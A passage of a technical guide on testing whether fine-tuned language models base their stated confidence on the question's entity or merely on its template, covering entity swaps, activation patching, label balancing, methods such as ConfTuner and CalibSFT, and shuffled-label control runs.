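To use such a test for template lookup, a developer has to add known entities, which SyntHal leaves out. If a model declines 80% of questions about invented people's birthplaces and 78% of questions about people whose birthplaces it has learned, its refusals hardly depend on the person, whereas a rate of only 5% for the second group would clearly show that they do. When the model gives answers, counting how often each one recurs helps. "United States" for Tedoso Hall could be a guess based on the name, but the same answer for nearly all 200 invented landmarks would point to a lookup.

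The main difficulty is that a made-up name may look made up. A model could easily reject "Bolo-03459" as an odd string without knowing anything about stars, and still state high confidence about a real but obscure star. An ordinary invented name may instead belong to real people, as Emily Brown does. Lu and colleagues checked all 3,000 subjects against Wikipedia and Wikidata and found only five that matched or nearly matched a real entry, but a name could still occur elsewhere in the training data.

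Real entities that are too recent to be in the model's training data avoid the first problem. Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after their models' training data ended. The titles look natural, although a new song can share its title with an old one.

### Changing the wording

The model may be looking up its answer by the exact words of the question or by the relation the question asks about. To find out which, the developer asks about the same people in several wordings, including some absent from the training data. The invented figures below show the confidence that a model trained only on the first wording states for Gould and an obscure poet.

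| Model | "Where was X born?" Gould / poet | "What is X's birthplace?" Gould / poet |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup keyed to the words | 20% / 20% | 65% / 65% |
| Lookup keyed to the relation | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Uses the entity | 95% / 10% | 90% / 15% |

Only the last model treats Gould and the poet differently, and it ranks them the same way under both wordings. With more people, the developer can calculate the rank correlation between a model's confidence under the two wordings. It should be high for a model that uses the entity and near zero for a lookup whose confidence varies at random. If the confidence is constant, the correlation is undefined. A high correlation doesn't show that the confidence is useful, because a model that always gave short names more confidence would have one too. The developer therefore still needs the within-template AUROC.

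Adding more wordings to the training data could stop the model from using the first lookup, but not the second, which already gives the same number for every wording.

A new wording can also change the question. "Where is X from?" might ask for a country, a home town or a birthplace, so lower confidence may be justified. The developer should check that accuracy is about the same under each wording, or compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. The developer can also keep the wording nearly fixed and change the relation, as in "Where was X born?" and "When was X born?" A lookup based on the word "born" might give both the same confidence even if the model is much better at places than at dates.

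Instructions around the question can have an even larger effect. In the main SyntHal runs, Lu and colleagues told the models to answer with a short phrase. They then repeated the test with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, and most of the models invented few or no answers. The rerun covered only invented subjects, so a model that had started to decline every question would have produced the same result. A developer who tries such an instruction should therefore test it on known entities as well.

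### Holding out whole relations

Developers often split their data at random into training and test questions. If there are 40 templates with 100 questions each, a random fifth of the questions will almost certainly include all 40 templates. A lookup table of each template's average accuracy in the training data will then be almost perfectly calibrated on the test, because every test template also appears in the training data.

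Leaving out whole relations prevents this. The developer might train on 30 relations and test on the other ten, and could train four times so that each relation is left out once. Similar relations should be left out together, because a model trained on "Who is X's father?" can reuse what it learned to answer "Who is X's mother?"

A lookup has no learned value for a new relation. It may fall back on its overall average or on the value for a similar relation, and if it states 50% confidence where the model is right 15% of the time, its ECE will be 0.35. But good average confidence on a new relation doesn't rule out a lookup. A model may have learned from pretraining that chief executives are harder to recall than countries, and could estimate a relation's overall accuracy well without considering any entity. The within-template AUROC is the better measure because it will still be 0.5 in that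 case. Even the text encoder from earlier, which had no access to the model, kept a little of its advantage when the ParaRel relations were new.

A model that passes on familiar relations and fails on new ones may be a lookup, or it may have learned to estimate whether its answer about a person's birthplace is correct without learning to do the same for universities. The within-template AUROC on the familiar relations can separate the two explanations, since a lookup's AUROC will be 0.5 even on those relations.

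Nobody seems to have published this test for a model fine-tuned on templates. The closest study, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025), holds out whole datasets. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence, using ten sampled answers to each training question to measure how many agreed with the most common one. The target confidence was the model's typical accuracy at that level of agreement, plus a little random noise. The targets therefore differed between questions of the same kind, unlike the category-level labels described earlier.

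They trained on MMLU-Pro (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. They used the other three datasets in the table below, which cover common misconceptions, medicine and law, only for testing.

| Test questions | In training? | AUROC before | AUROC after training on this set alone | AUROC after training on all three | ECE before | ECE after training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
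| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.67 | – | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | No | 0.71 | – | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench | No | 0.58 | – | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Training on all three datasets raised AUROC by an average of 0.17 on new questions from those datasets and by 0.05 on the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains came from better confidence estimates rather than better answers. The improvement on medicine and law is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning can teach something more general, since memorising a confidence value for each kind of training question wouldn't obviously help there.

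It is weaker evidence about entities because each dataset mixes many kinds of question, and LegalBench covers several areas of law. The model may only have become better at judging which kinds are hard for it, which is the pooling problem described earlier. The smaller gain on unfamiliar datasets also doesn't show that the rest of the gain on familiar ones came from shortcuts, because the subjects and answer formats differed too. On TruthfulQA, discrimination improved while calibration got worse, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have missed the improvement.

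Steyvers and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1-mini two questions at a time and asked which one it was more likely to get right. If both questions used the same template with different people, this would be an entity swap in a single prompt, and a model that takes its confidence from the template would have no basis for choosing. But the comparison can't replace a test of stated confidence, because training the model on one task didn't improve its performance on the other. A model could therefore pick the birthplace question it is more likely to get right and still write 20% next to both. Training on both tasks raised AUROC on the three unfamiliar datasets to 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66.

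### Changing the accuracy level

Testing a model on questions where its accuracy is higher or lower than in training will show whether its confidence only matches its average accuracy in training. The test is most informative when all the questions use the same template, because the wording then doesn't indicate the accuracy level.

Suppose a developer divides people by fame into three groups, and the fine-tuned model gets 90%, 60% and 30% of their birthplaces right. A lookup states the same average confidence in all three groups. A model that uses the entity might state 85%, 65% and 40%. Its confidence falls by 45 points while accuracy falls by 60, a ratio of 0.75, compared with 0 for the lookup.

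In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) varied accuracy more broadly, using questions about medical images. They trained two small models that accept images, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to state confidence. They trained on OmniMedVQA, the easiest of three benchmarks, and tested on all three because, as they point out, a method that does well at only one level of accuracy may just have learned the average. The table shows the results for MedGemma, including ConfTuner, the Brier-based method mentioned earlier.

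| Benchmark | Accuracy before training | ECE, original model | ECE, ConfTuner | ECE, new method | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 0.146 | 0.074 | 0.184 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.445 | 0.299 | 0.097 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.656 | 0.561 | 0.184 | 0.514 |

The original model and ConfTuner each stated similar confidence across all three benchmarks, so their calibration got much worse as accuracy fell. ConfTuner's ECE for Qwen2-VL also rose, from 0.068 to 0.229 to 0.360. On OmniMedVQA alone, ConfTuner would have looked better calibrated than the new method on both models.

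The new method's confidence followed accuracy to some extent. For MedGemma, its mean confidence on OmniMedVQA works out at about 64%. On MedXpertQA it was at most 42%, because mean confidence and accuracy never differ by more than the ECE. Confidence therefore fell by at least 22 points, while accuracy fell by 57. For Qwen2-VL, confidence fell by at least 7 points, and the Brier score of 0.278 on MedXpertQA was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. Part of the method's loss pulls confidence towards 50%, which may explain some of this.

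The last row of the table also shows the limit of the test. MedGemma's confidence fell on MedXpertQA, but an AUROC of 0.514 means that it barely separated right answers from wrong ones there. The model may have lowered its confidence on all the questions because they looked hard or unfamiliar, and a lookup based on the kind of question would pass the test in the same way. Lowering confidence on every question may also have been the best it could do, since its 24% accuracy is about what guessing gives with four options. The test is therefore stronger within one template, and each group still needs its own AUROC.

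During training, Senoglu and colleagues put each question to the model in four conditions, combining the real image or a black one with the original answer options or changed ones. One term of the loss penalized the model when the difference in confidence between two conditions did not match the difference in accuracy. Without this term, MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA fell from 0.926 to 0.736, while its ECE improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.166. Part of the fall in AUROC may reflect a change in the answers, because accuracy also dropped, from 80.5% to 71.9%.

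Replacing the image with a black one removes the evidence but keeps the question, much as masking a person's name does. If accuracy then drops but the model's confidence doesn't, the confidence wasn't based on the image.

### Copying the entity's internal state

A developer who has access to the model's weights can also change the entity without changing the text. In activation patching, they copy part of the model's internal state from one question, the donor, into another, the recipient:

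1. Ask "Where was Glenn Gould born?" and save the internal state at the last token of his name, at one layer of the model.
2. Ask the same question about an obscure poet, and replace the state at the last token of the poet's name, at the same layer, with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish, and check whether its output has moved towards the output for Gould.

The usual measure is the share of the difference that the copy recovers:

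share = (c_patched − c_recipient) / (c_donor − c_recipient)

If the model's stated confidence is 90% for Gould, 10% for the poet and 70% for the poet after the copy, the share is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75. The copied state therefore contains information about Gould that affects the confidence.

The choice of layer matters because a model builds up information about a subject gradually. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports that replacing the subject's later-layer states with early-layer ones reduced how often attributes were successfully extracted by up to 50%. Copying Gould's state from too early a layer might therefore transfer his name but little of what the model knows about him. In the Gemma 2 models, Ferrando and colleagues found that early attention layers merge the parts of a name into its last token, and later ones carry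 the relevant attributes from that token to the end of the question. The last token of the name, in the middle layers, is therefore a sensible place to start.

Ferrando and colleagues also found signals at that token for whether the model recognises the entity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal state into a small number of features from a large dictionary. One feature was active for known entities, such as Michael Jordan, and another for unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished known from unknown players, films, cities and songs.

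These features influenced whether the model answered. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline nearly every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature from the model's weights made it decline much less often. The strengthening was about twice the size of the normal internal state, but random features of the same strength served as a comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

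The dictionary came from the base model, which wasn't trained to decline questions. Its features also control refusals in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning used an existing signal. The experiments don't cover stated confidence or narrow fine-tuning on templates, but they suggest a useful check. If the unknown-entity feature is active for the poet but not for Gould, and the fine-tuned model still answers "I don't know" for both, the model has information that distinguishes them but isn't using it.

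### Patching stated confidence

Testing confidence that the model states after its answer needs more care. Suppose the model has answered "Lyon" for the poet, and the developer copies in Gould's state but leaves "Lyon" in place. A model that uses the entity should now be less confident, since Gould wasn't born in Lyon. The developer should either let the model write a new answer after the copy or test the confidence it states before answering.

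There is also evidence that the model prepares its confidence at a different point from the name. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, mainly on TriviaQA. Without fine-tuning the model for the task, they gave it a question and its earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence. To find where the rating came from, they replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which dropped the model's confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original internal state one position at a time.

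Restoring the line break directly after the answer brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the next token had almost no effect. Restoring the colon just before the rating brought back nearly all of the confidence, but only in later layers. The colon result is less informative because the late-layer state there is already close to the output, so copying it mostly copies the rating.

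In another experiment, they copied the state at the line break from one question into another. Copying from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse raised it. Copying between two questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no such shift. Any patching test should include this last comparison as a control, because without it a developer could mistake general disruption for an effect of the entity. In the example with Gould, the developer should also copy in the state of a second obscure poet. If that moves the confidence from 10% to 14%, then 4 of the 60 points gained from Gould's state may have nothing to do with him.

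If the lookup is complete, the model gives 20% for both Gould and the poet, so the formula's denominator is zero and the formula can't be used. The developer can instead compare the probabilities of the possible confidence values, which may differ slightly even if the written number is the same. They can also patch the template. In "What is the capital of X?", the internal states at the words before X can't contain information about the entity, because the model processes text from left to right. If copying those states into a question that normally gets 20% confidence raises it to 80%, the template is driving the number.

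### When patching finds nothing

If Gould's state has no effect on the confidence, the model may be using a lookup, but there are other explanations. The copy may have come from a layer where the model hadn't yet retrieved much about him, or gone into a layer where it had already passed the poet's details on to later tokens. Information about the entity may also reach the confidence by several routes, so changing one leaves the others intact. Kumaran and colleagues restored only one position at one layer and recovered only part of the confidence at the line break. They suggest that the rating may depend on several overlapping mechanisms, in which case we would expect a weak effect at one point.

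A search for features can fail for similar reasons. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a search through 32,768 features in a small model. One feature clearly contributed to refusals, but no comparable feature marked wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic, the phrasing and the format of the attempt, which come mostly from the question. This fits a model with no general signal for being wrong, but the signal could also be spread over many features or be missing from the feature dictionary, which came from the base version of the model. Ferrando and colleagues found features that predicted wrong answers in other models, so the result may not apply beyond the model tested.

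A positive control makes a null result more informative. Suppose that copying Gould's state changes the model's answer from "Lyon" to "Toronto", but the confidence that follows stays at 20%. The copy transferred a fact about Gould, so it didn't miss the entity altogether. If the same happens with many pairs and at several layers, and the confidence also stayed the same in the ordinary entity swap, a lookup is the most likely explanation. If the answer doesn't change either, the copy probably failed, and the developer can't use the test to draw conclusions about the confidence.

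## Changing the training and testing again

The best change to training depends on why the model learned the lookup. The table lists five causes, each with a remedy and the test result that should improve if the remedy worked.

| Cause | Remedy | Test that should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Every question in a template has the same label | Label each question with its own outcome or success rate | Within-template AUROC, entity swap |
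| The template predicts most of the labels | Balance the labels within each template | Within-template AUROC (ECE gets worse until recalibration) |
| The lookup minimizes the loss | Score each confidence against its own outcome with a proper score | Brier score compared with the lookup's, resolution within templates |
| The model starts with only a few confidence values | Fine-tune on varied confidence targets before reinforcement learning | Spread of confidence values, then within-template AUROC |
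| Answers drift towards common training answers | Average with the original model, or mix pretraining data into fine-tuning | Accuracy where the template's most common answer is wrong |

A developer should start with the labels, because the other remedies can't make up for bad ones. If every question about a capital has the target 80%, even a proper scoring rule gives the best score to a model that recognizes the template and answers 80% regardless of the entity.

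### Giving each question its own label

The label for a question can be the outcome of one answer or the success rate over several. Using a single outcome means sampling only one answer per question, but it requires a suitable loss. Suppose a model gets a question right in 80% of attempts and can't tell which ones. If it is trained with cross-entropy to write the outcome as text, it will write "100%" four times in five and "0%" otherwise, for an expected squared error of 0.32. Always writing "80%" would give 0.16. Training on success rates avoids this problem because the label is already "80%".

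Measuring success rates takes more compute because the model has to answer each question many times. Wang and colleagues needed about 147 GPU-hours to sample 50 responses to each of nearly 37,000 mathematical problems, and about 32 GPU-hours to sample ten. Those responses could run to thousands of tokens, so short factual answers should take far less.

### Balancing labels within each template

Even with individual labels, the template can still be highly predictive. In the running example, 80 of the 100 answers about capitals are right and 80 of the 100 about birthplaces are wrong, so a model can do fairly well by learning only those two rates.

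Balancing the training data removes this advantage. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) gives the standard method, which is to divide the data into groups and draw a random subset of each, as large as the smallest group. Here the groups are the right and wrong answers within each template, and the smallest has 20 members. The developer keeps all 20 wrong capitals and a random 20 of the 80 right ones, then all 20 right birthplaces and a random 20 of the 80 wrong ones.

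The next table shows the effect on the two kinds of question that the entity predictor can separate, those where the model seems to have the answer stored and those where it doesn't.

| Questions | Right / wrong before | Right / wrong after | Share right before | Share right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, known | 76 / 4 | 19 / 4 | 95% | 83% |
| Capitals, unknown | 4 / 16 | 1 / 16 | 20% | 6% |
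| Birthplaces, known | 16 / 4 | 16 / 1 | 80% | 94% |
| Birthplaces, unknown | 4 / 76 | 4 / 19 | 5% | 17% |

Half of the labels in each template are now "right", so a lookup can do no better than write 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 on the balanced data. A model that uses the entity can reach 0.11. Using the entity now improves the score by 0.14, up from 0.09, so training rewards it more strongly.

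The drawback of balancing is that the training data no longer match the questions people ask. A model that fits the balanced data perfectly will be underconfident about capitals and overconfident about birthplaces in normal use, with an ECE of 0.13. Its pooled AUROC also falls from 0.94 to 0.90, because it now ranks known birthplaces above known capitals. The AUROC within each template stays at 0.875. A developer who checked only the pooled scores would think balancing had made the model worse.

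Recalibration can restore the right values. Let p be the confidence learned from the balanced data and a_r the model's accuracy on relation r in normal use. Then

p_use / (1 − p_use) = p / (1 − p) × a_r / (1 − a_r)

For a known birthplace, the balanced odds are 16 to 1. Multiplying by 20/80 gives 4 to 1, or 80%, which is correct. Each relation needs its own correction, because a single curve that never goes down can't lower the 94% for known birthplaces to 80% while raising the 83% for known capitals to 95%. Correcting each relation separately makes the confidence depend on the relation again, but the model now also distinguishes between entities, so the relation adds to the information about the entity instead of replacing it.

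Balancing also discarded 120 of the 200 examples. Giving the rarer labels more weight would keep every example, but *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that reweighting matched subsampling only when training stopped at a carefully chosen point. Another option is to add examples. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) rebalanced text-classification data with new examples written by ChatGPT. For factual questions, the equivalent is to find more people whose birthplaces the model gets right.

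These results come from classification and don't cover stated confidence. They also suggest that balancing can reduce performance when the shortcut still works. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a model fine-tuned on balanced data as its reference for tests where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. On tests where the shortcut still held, methods that left it in place performed best.

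Balancing by template leaves other cues in place, such as fame or nationality. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that stronger models keep finding smaller correlations to exploit, and that a fully balanced dataset would lose useful knowledge about the world. This is an opinion paper, but the T5 experiments described earlier support its second point for answers, since making all answers equally common removed about half of the benefit of fine-tuning. Balancing therefore suits confidence labels better than answers.

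### ConfTuner's loss

*ConfTuner* applies a proper score directly to the confidence tokens, using one outcome per question. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model answers a question, and a checker marks the answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0).
2. At the point where the model would write its confidence, the program reads its raw scores for the numbers 0 to 100 and converts them into probabilities q₀ to q₁₀₀ that add up to 1.
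3. The program calculates the squared error of every number and averages these errors using the probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the weights to lower this average.

The loss, which the paper calls the tokenized Brier score, is

ℓ = Σ_i q_i (y − i/N)²

with N = 100. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to writing "90" and 0.3 to writing "20". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.58. If it is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.20.

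This is a proper score for the same reason as the ordinary Brier score. The expected loss is a weighted average of the numbers' expected squared errors, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the number closest to the true chance that the answer is right. A model that is right 80% of the time should now always write "80", which avoids the problem with copying outcomes as text.

The loss covers all 101 numbers at once, so training doesn't depend on which one the model samples. But a number the model almost never writes still gets a very small update, which is the obstacle Wang and colleagues found in reinforcement learning.

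*ConfTuner* criticises category-level labels, such as those Lin and colleagues used for arithmetic, for assuming that all questions in a category are equally uncertain. It also avoids success rates, because the repeated sampling they require takes a lot of computation and is noisy. Its training set had one response to each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several facts. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

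| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The AUROC figures are averages of separate scores for each question set, and the gains were uneven. On StrategyQA, Ministral's AUROC stayed at 0.51.

### Whether ConfTuner's results rule out a lookup

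The paper reports no AUROC within templates, no entity swap and no control with shuffled labels. Several of its other experiments give indirect evidence on the question.

The best evidence that Llama learned more than values for familiar kinds of question is its improvement on school mathematics. After training on HotpotQA, its AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.50 to 0.70, and memorised values for encyclopedia questions would hardly help there. Training on GSM8K, however, did not help Llama judge which facts it knew. Its AUROC was then 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.60 on TriviaQA, slightly below its scores before any training.

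Llama also did worse when it had to state its confidence before answering, with an average AUROC of 0.64 instead of 0.67. A lookup based only on the question should give the same confidence before or after the answer. But the drop is small, and the reversed order may have been unfamiliar to the model.

Another experiment trained Llama to judge GPT-4o's answers. Llama reached an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Because Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal state, much of what this kind of training teaches may be available to any capable reader of the question and answer.

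Finally, a linear layer trained on the last internal state of the unchanged Llama reached 0.66, nearly as high as fine-tuning the whole model. So most of the useful information was already there before training, as in the probe results described earlier, but it could still be about the kind of question rather than the entity. A developer can find out which it is for a particular model by applying the same loss to template questions and scoring each template separately.

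### CalibSFT's starting point

Wang and colleagues designed CalibSFT for models that start reinforcement learning with only a few confidence values. It is a stage of supervised fine-tuning that comes first:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question and mark them.
2. Give each response the mixed target described earlier, half from the question's success rate and half from whether that response was right.
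3. Draw the same number of responses for each of the 100 target values.
4. Train the confidence on all of these responses, but train the reasoning and answers only on the right ones.

Without the third step, 61% of the targets would have been exactly 0% or 100%. The fourth step keeps low-confidence examples in the data without training the model to repeat its mistakes. The filter in the first Gemma experiment had removed almost all of the low-confidence examples.

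In a smaller comparison on mathematical questions, without reinforcement learning, weighting success rate and outcome equally gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for success rates alone and 0.68 for outcomes alone. Half is the most weight the success rate can have while every right response still gets a higher target than every wrong one.

They then ran five reinforcement learning methods on Qwen3-8B, with and without CalibSFT. All the training questions were mathematical. Each cell shows two averages over eight benchmarks, first without CalibSFT and then with it.

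| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

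Both scores improved for every method, and average accuracy rose slightly. This is good evidence that a wider range of starting values helps reinforcement learning.

The supervised stage isn't enough without reinforcement learning. On the non-mathematical questions, CalibSFT alone lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

The PopQA results are the most relevant to template lookup, because PopQA's questions ask for facts about named entities. CalibSFT lowered ECE there for all five methods. AUROC rose for two methods and fell for three, though two of the falls were under 0.01. The model answered about 21% of PopQA questions correctly, so it could have improved its calibration just by lowering its confidence on every answer.

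Balancing confidence values across the whole training set is also different from balancing them within each template. Suppose a training set has 100 questions about capitals, all with the target 80%, and 100 about birthplaces, all with the target 20%. The two values are equally common, so the set is balanced in CalibSFT's sense, but a lookup from template to confidence still fits it perfectly. For template questions, the developer should give each template the same mix of confidence values, grouped into a few wide bands if examples are scarce.

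Before reinforcement learning, balancing across confidence values lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80, and raised the effective number of confidence values from about 3 to 30. Wang and colleagues made this comparison only for the supervised stage, so it doesn't show how much balancing contributed to the final results.

### Reducing answer shortcuts

If the problem is in the answers, the developer can use what the model knew before fine-tuning. In 2023, Kazemi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the T5 model, using the three pairings of training and test data described earlier.

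Model mixing uses both the fine-tuned model and the original model to answer a question, averaging the scores they give each possible answer. The original model works best with ten worked examples in its prompt. Mixture fine-tuning changes the training by adding up to 15 examples of the model's pretraining task for each factual query in a batch. For T5, that task is filling in blanks in ordinary text. The added examples expose the model to names at roughly their natural frequencies while it learns the new task.

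| Method | Average Hit@1 | Hit@1, high mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.8 | 18.0 |
| Original model with ten examples | 38.9 | 27.0 |
| Mixture fine-tuning | 39.3 | 19.5 |
| Model mixing | 42.2 | 26.2 |
| Both remedies | 42.5 | 26.7 |

Together, the remedies raised the average from 37.8 to 42.5, a relative gain of 12.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from model mixing, which needs no extra training but runs two models for every question. When none of the test answers had appeared in training, the original model with examples still did slightly better than the combination.

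Combining the two remedies also reduced the bias towards rare places. When the model trained on balanced answers named one of the ten rare places, it was right 14.4% of the time without the remedies and 64.6% with both. The size of the gain may differ in current models, but a good test of a remedy is still whether the model names common training answers less often when they are wrong.

Averaging in another confidence score won't fix a model that bases its confidence on the question template. If the fine-tuned model writes 20% for every birthplace, the average ranks people exactly as the other score does, so the developer might as well use that score directly.

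### Retesting with shuffled labels

After changing the training, the developer should repeat the tests on questions that played no part in choosing the remedy. The retest needs four things:

1. **Fresh entities.** None of the people or places should appear in the training data, in earlier tests or in the data used to choose between saved versions.
2. **At least one unseen relation.** No wording of it, and no close relative, should appear in training.
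3. **A control run.** The developer trains a second model on the same questions with the same settings, but shuffles the confidence labels within each template.
4. **A pass criterion.** The developer writes it down before training either model.

The control shuffles labels among questions that share a template. Palau may get France's label for the capital question, and Gould may get an obscure poet's for the birthplace question. Each template keeps the same mix of labels, so a model that relies only on the template can learn as much as before. Any link between a label and an entity is now accidental and won't help on new entities. The control therefore shows how well a model can do from the template alone.

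Shuffling across the whole dataset, as in the Gemma control, also breaks the link between templates and labels. A model can therefore beat that control just by learning that questions about capitals are easier than questions about birthplaces. The running example shows the scores to expect if each model learns everything it can from its labels.

| Training labels | What the model can learn | Pooled AUROC | Within-template AUROC | Brier |
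|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across all questions | Overall accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled within each template | Accuracy on each relation | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Not shuffled | Accuracy on each relation and differences between entities | 0.94 | 0.875 | 0.07 |

If the model trained on real labels scores 0.80, 0.50 and 0.16, it has learned only the lookup, even though its pooled AUROC is 0.30 higher than the first control's.

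Shuffling labels within a template changes nothing if they are all the same. With category-level labels, the control's training file would therefore be identical to the original, which proves without any training that those labels contain no information about individual entities. If the developer has balanced the templates, the control should have about the same confidence for every relation.

The control may score above 0.5 within templates if the model could already state useful confidence before fine-tuning and the shuffled labels didn't erase that ability, so the original model is worth scoring too. Both runs should use the same fixed answers where possible, to keep their Brier scores comparable.

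A pass criterion for a test with 40 familiar relations and 100 questions on each might be:

- On fresh entities, the average within-template AUROC is at least 0.05 higher than the control's, and the 95% interval for the difference, from a bootstrap over entities, lies above zero.
- On the unseen relation, the 95% interval for AUROC lies above 0.5. This needs several hundred questions about that relation alone.
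- After the same recalibration of both models on separate data, the Brier score is lower than the control's.
- Accuracy is no more than two points below that of the model before confidence training.

These thresholds are examples, and the right ones depend on the application. Training each version with several random seeds also helps. When Wang and colleagues repeated two of their methods with three seeds each, the standard deviation of average AUROC was below 0.01, but results on a smaller test could vary more.

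A model that meets the criterion on familiar relations but not on the unseen one may still be useful if the application involves only relations from its training. If it fails on both, the earlier comparison with agreement among sampled answers can show whether the model has information that it still hasn't learned to use in its answers.
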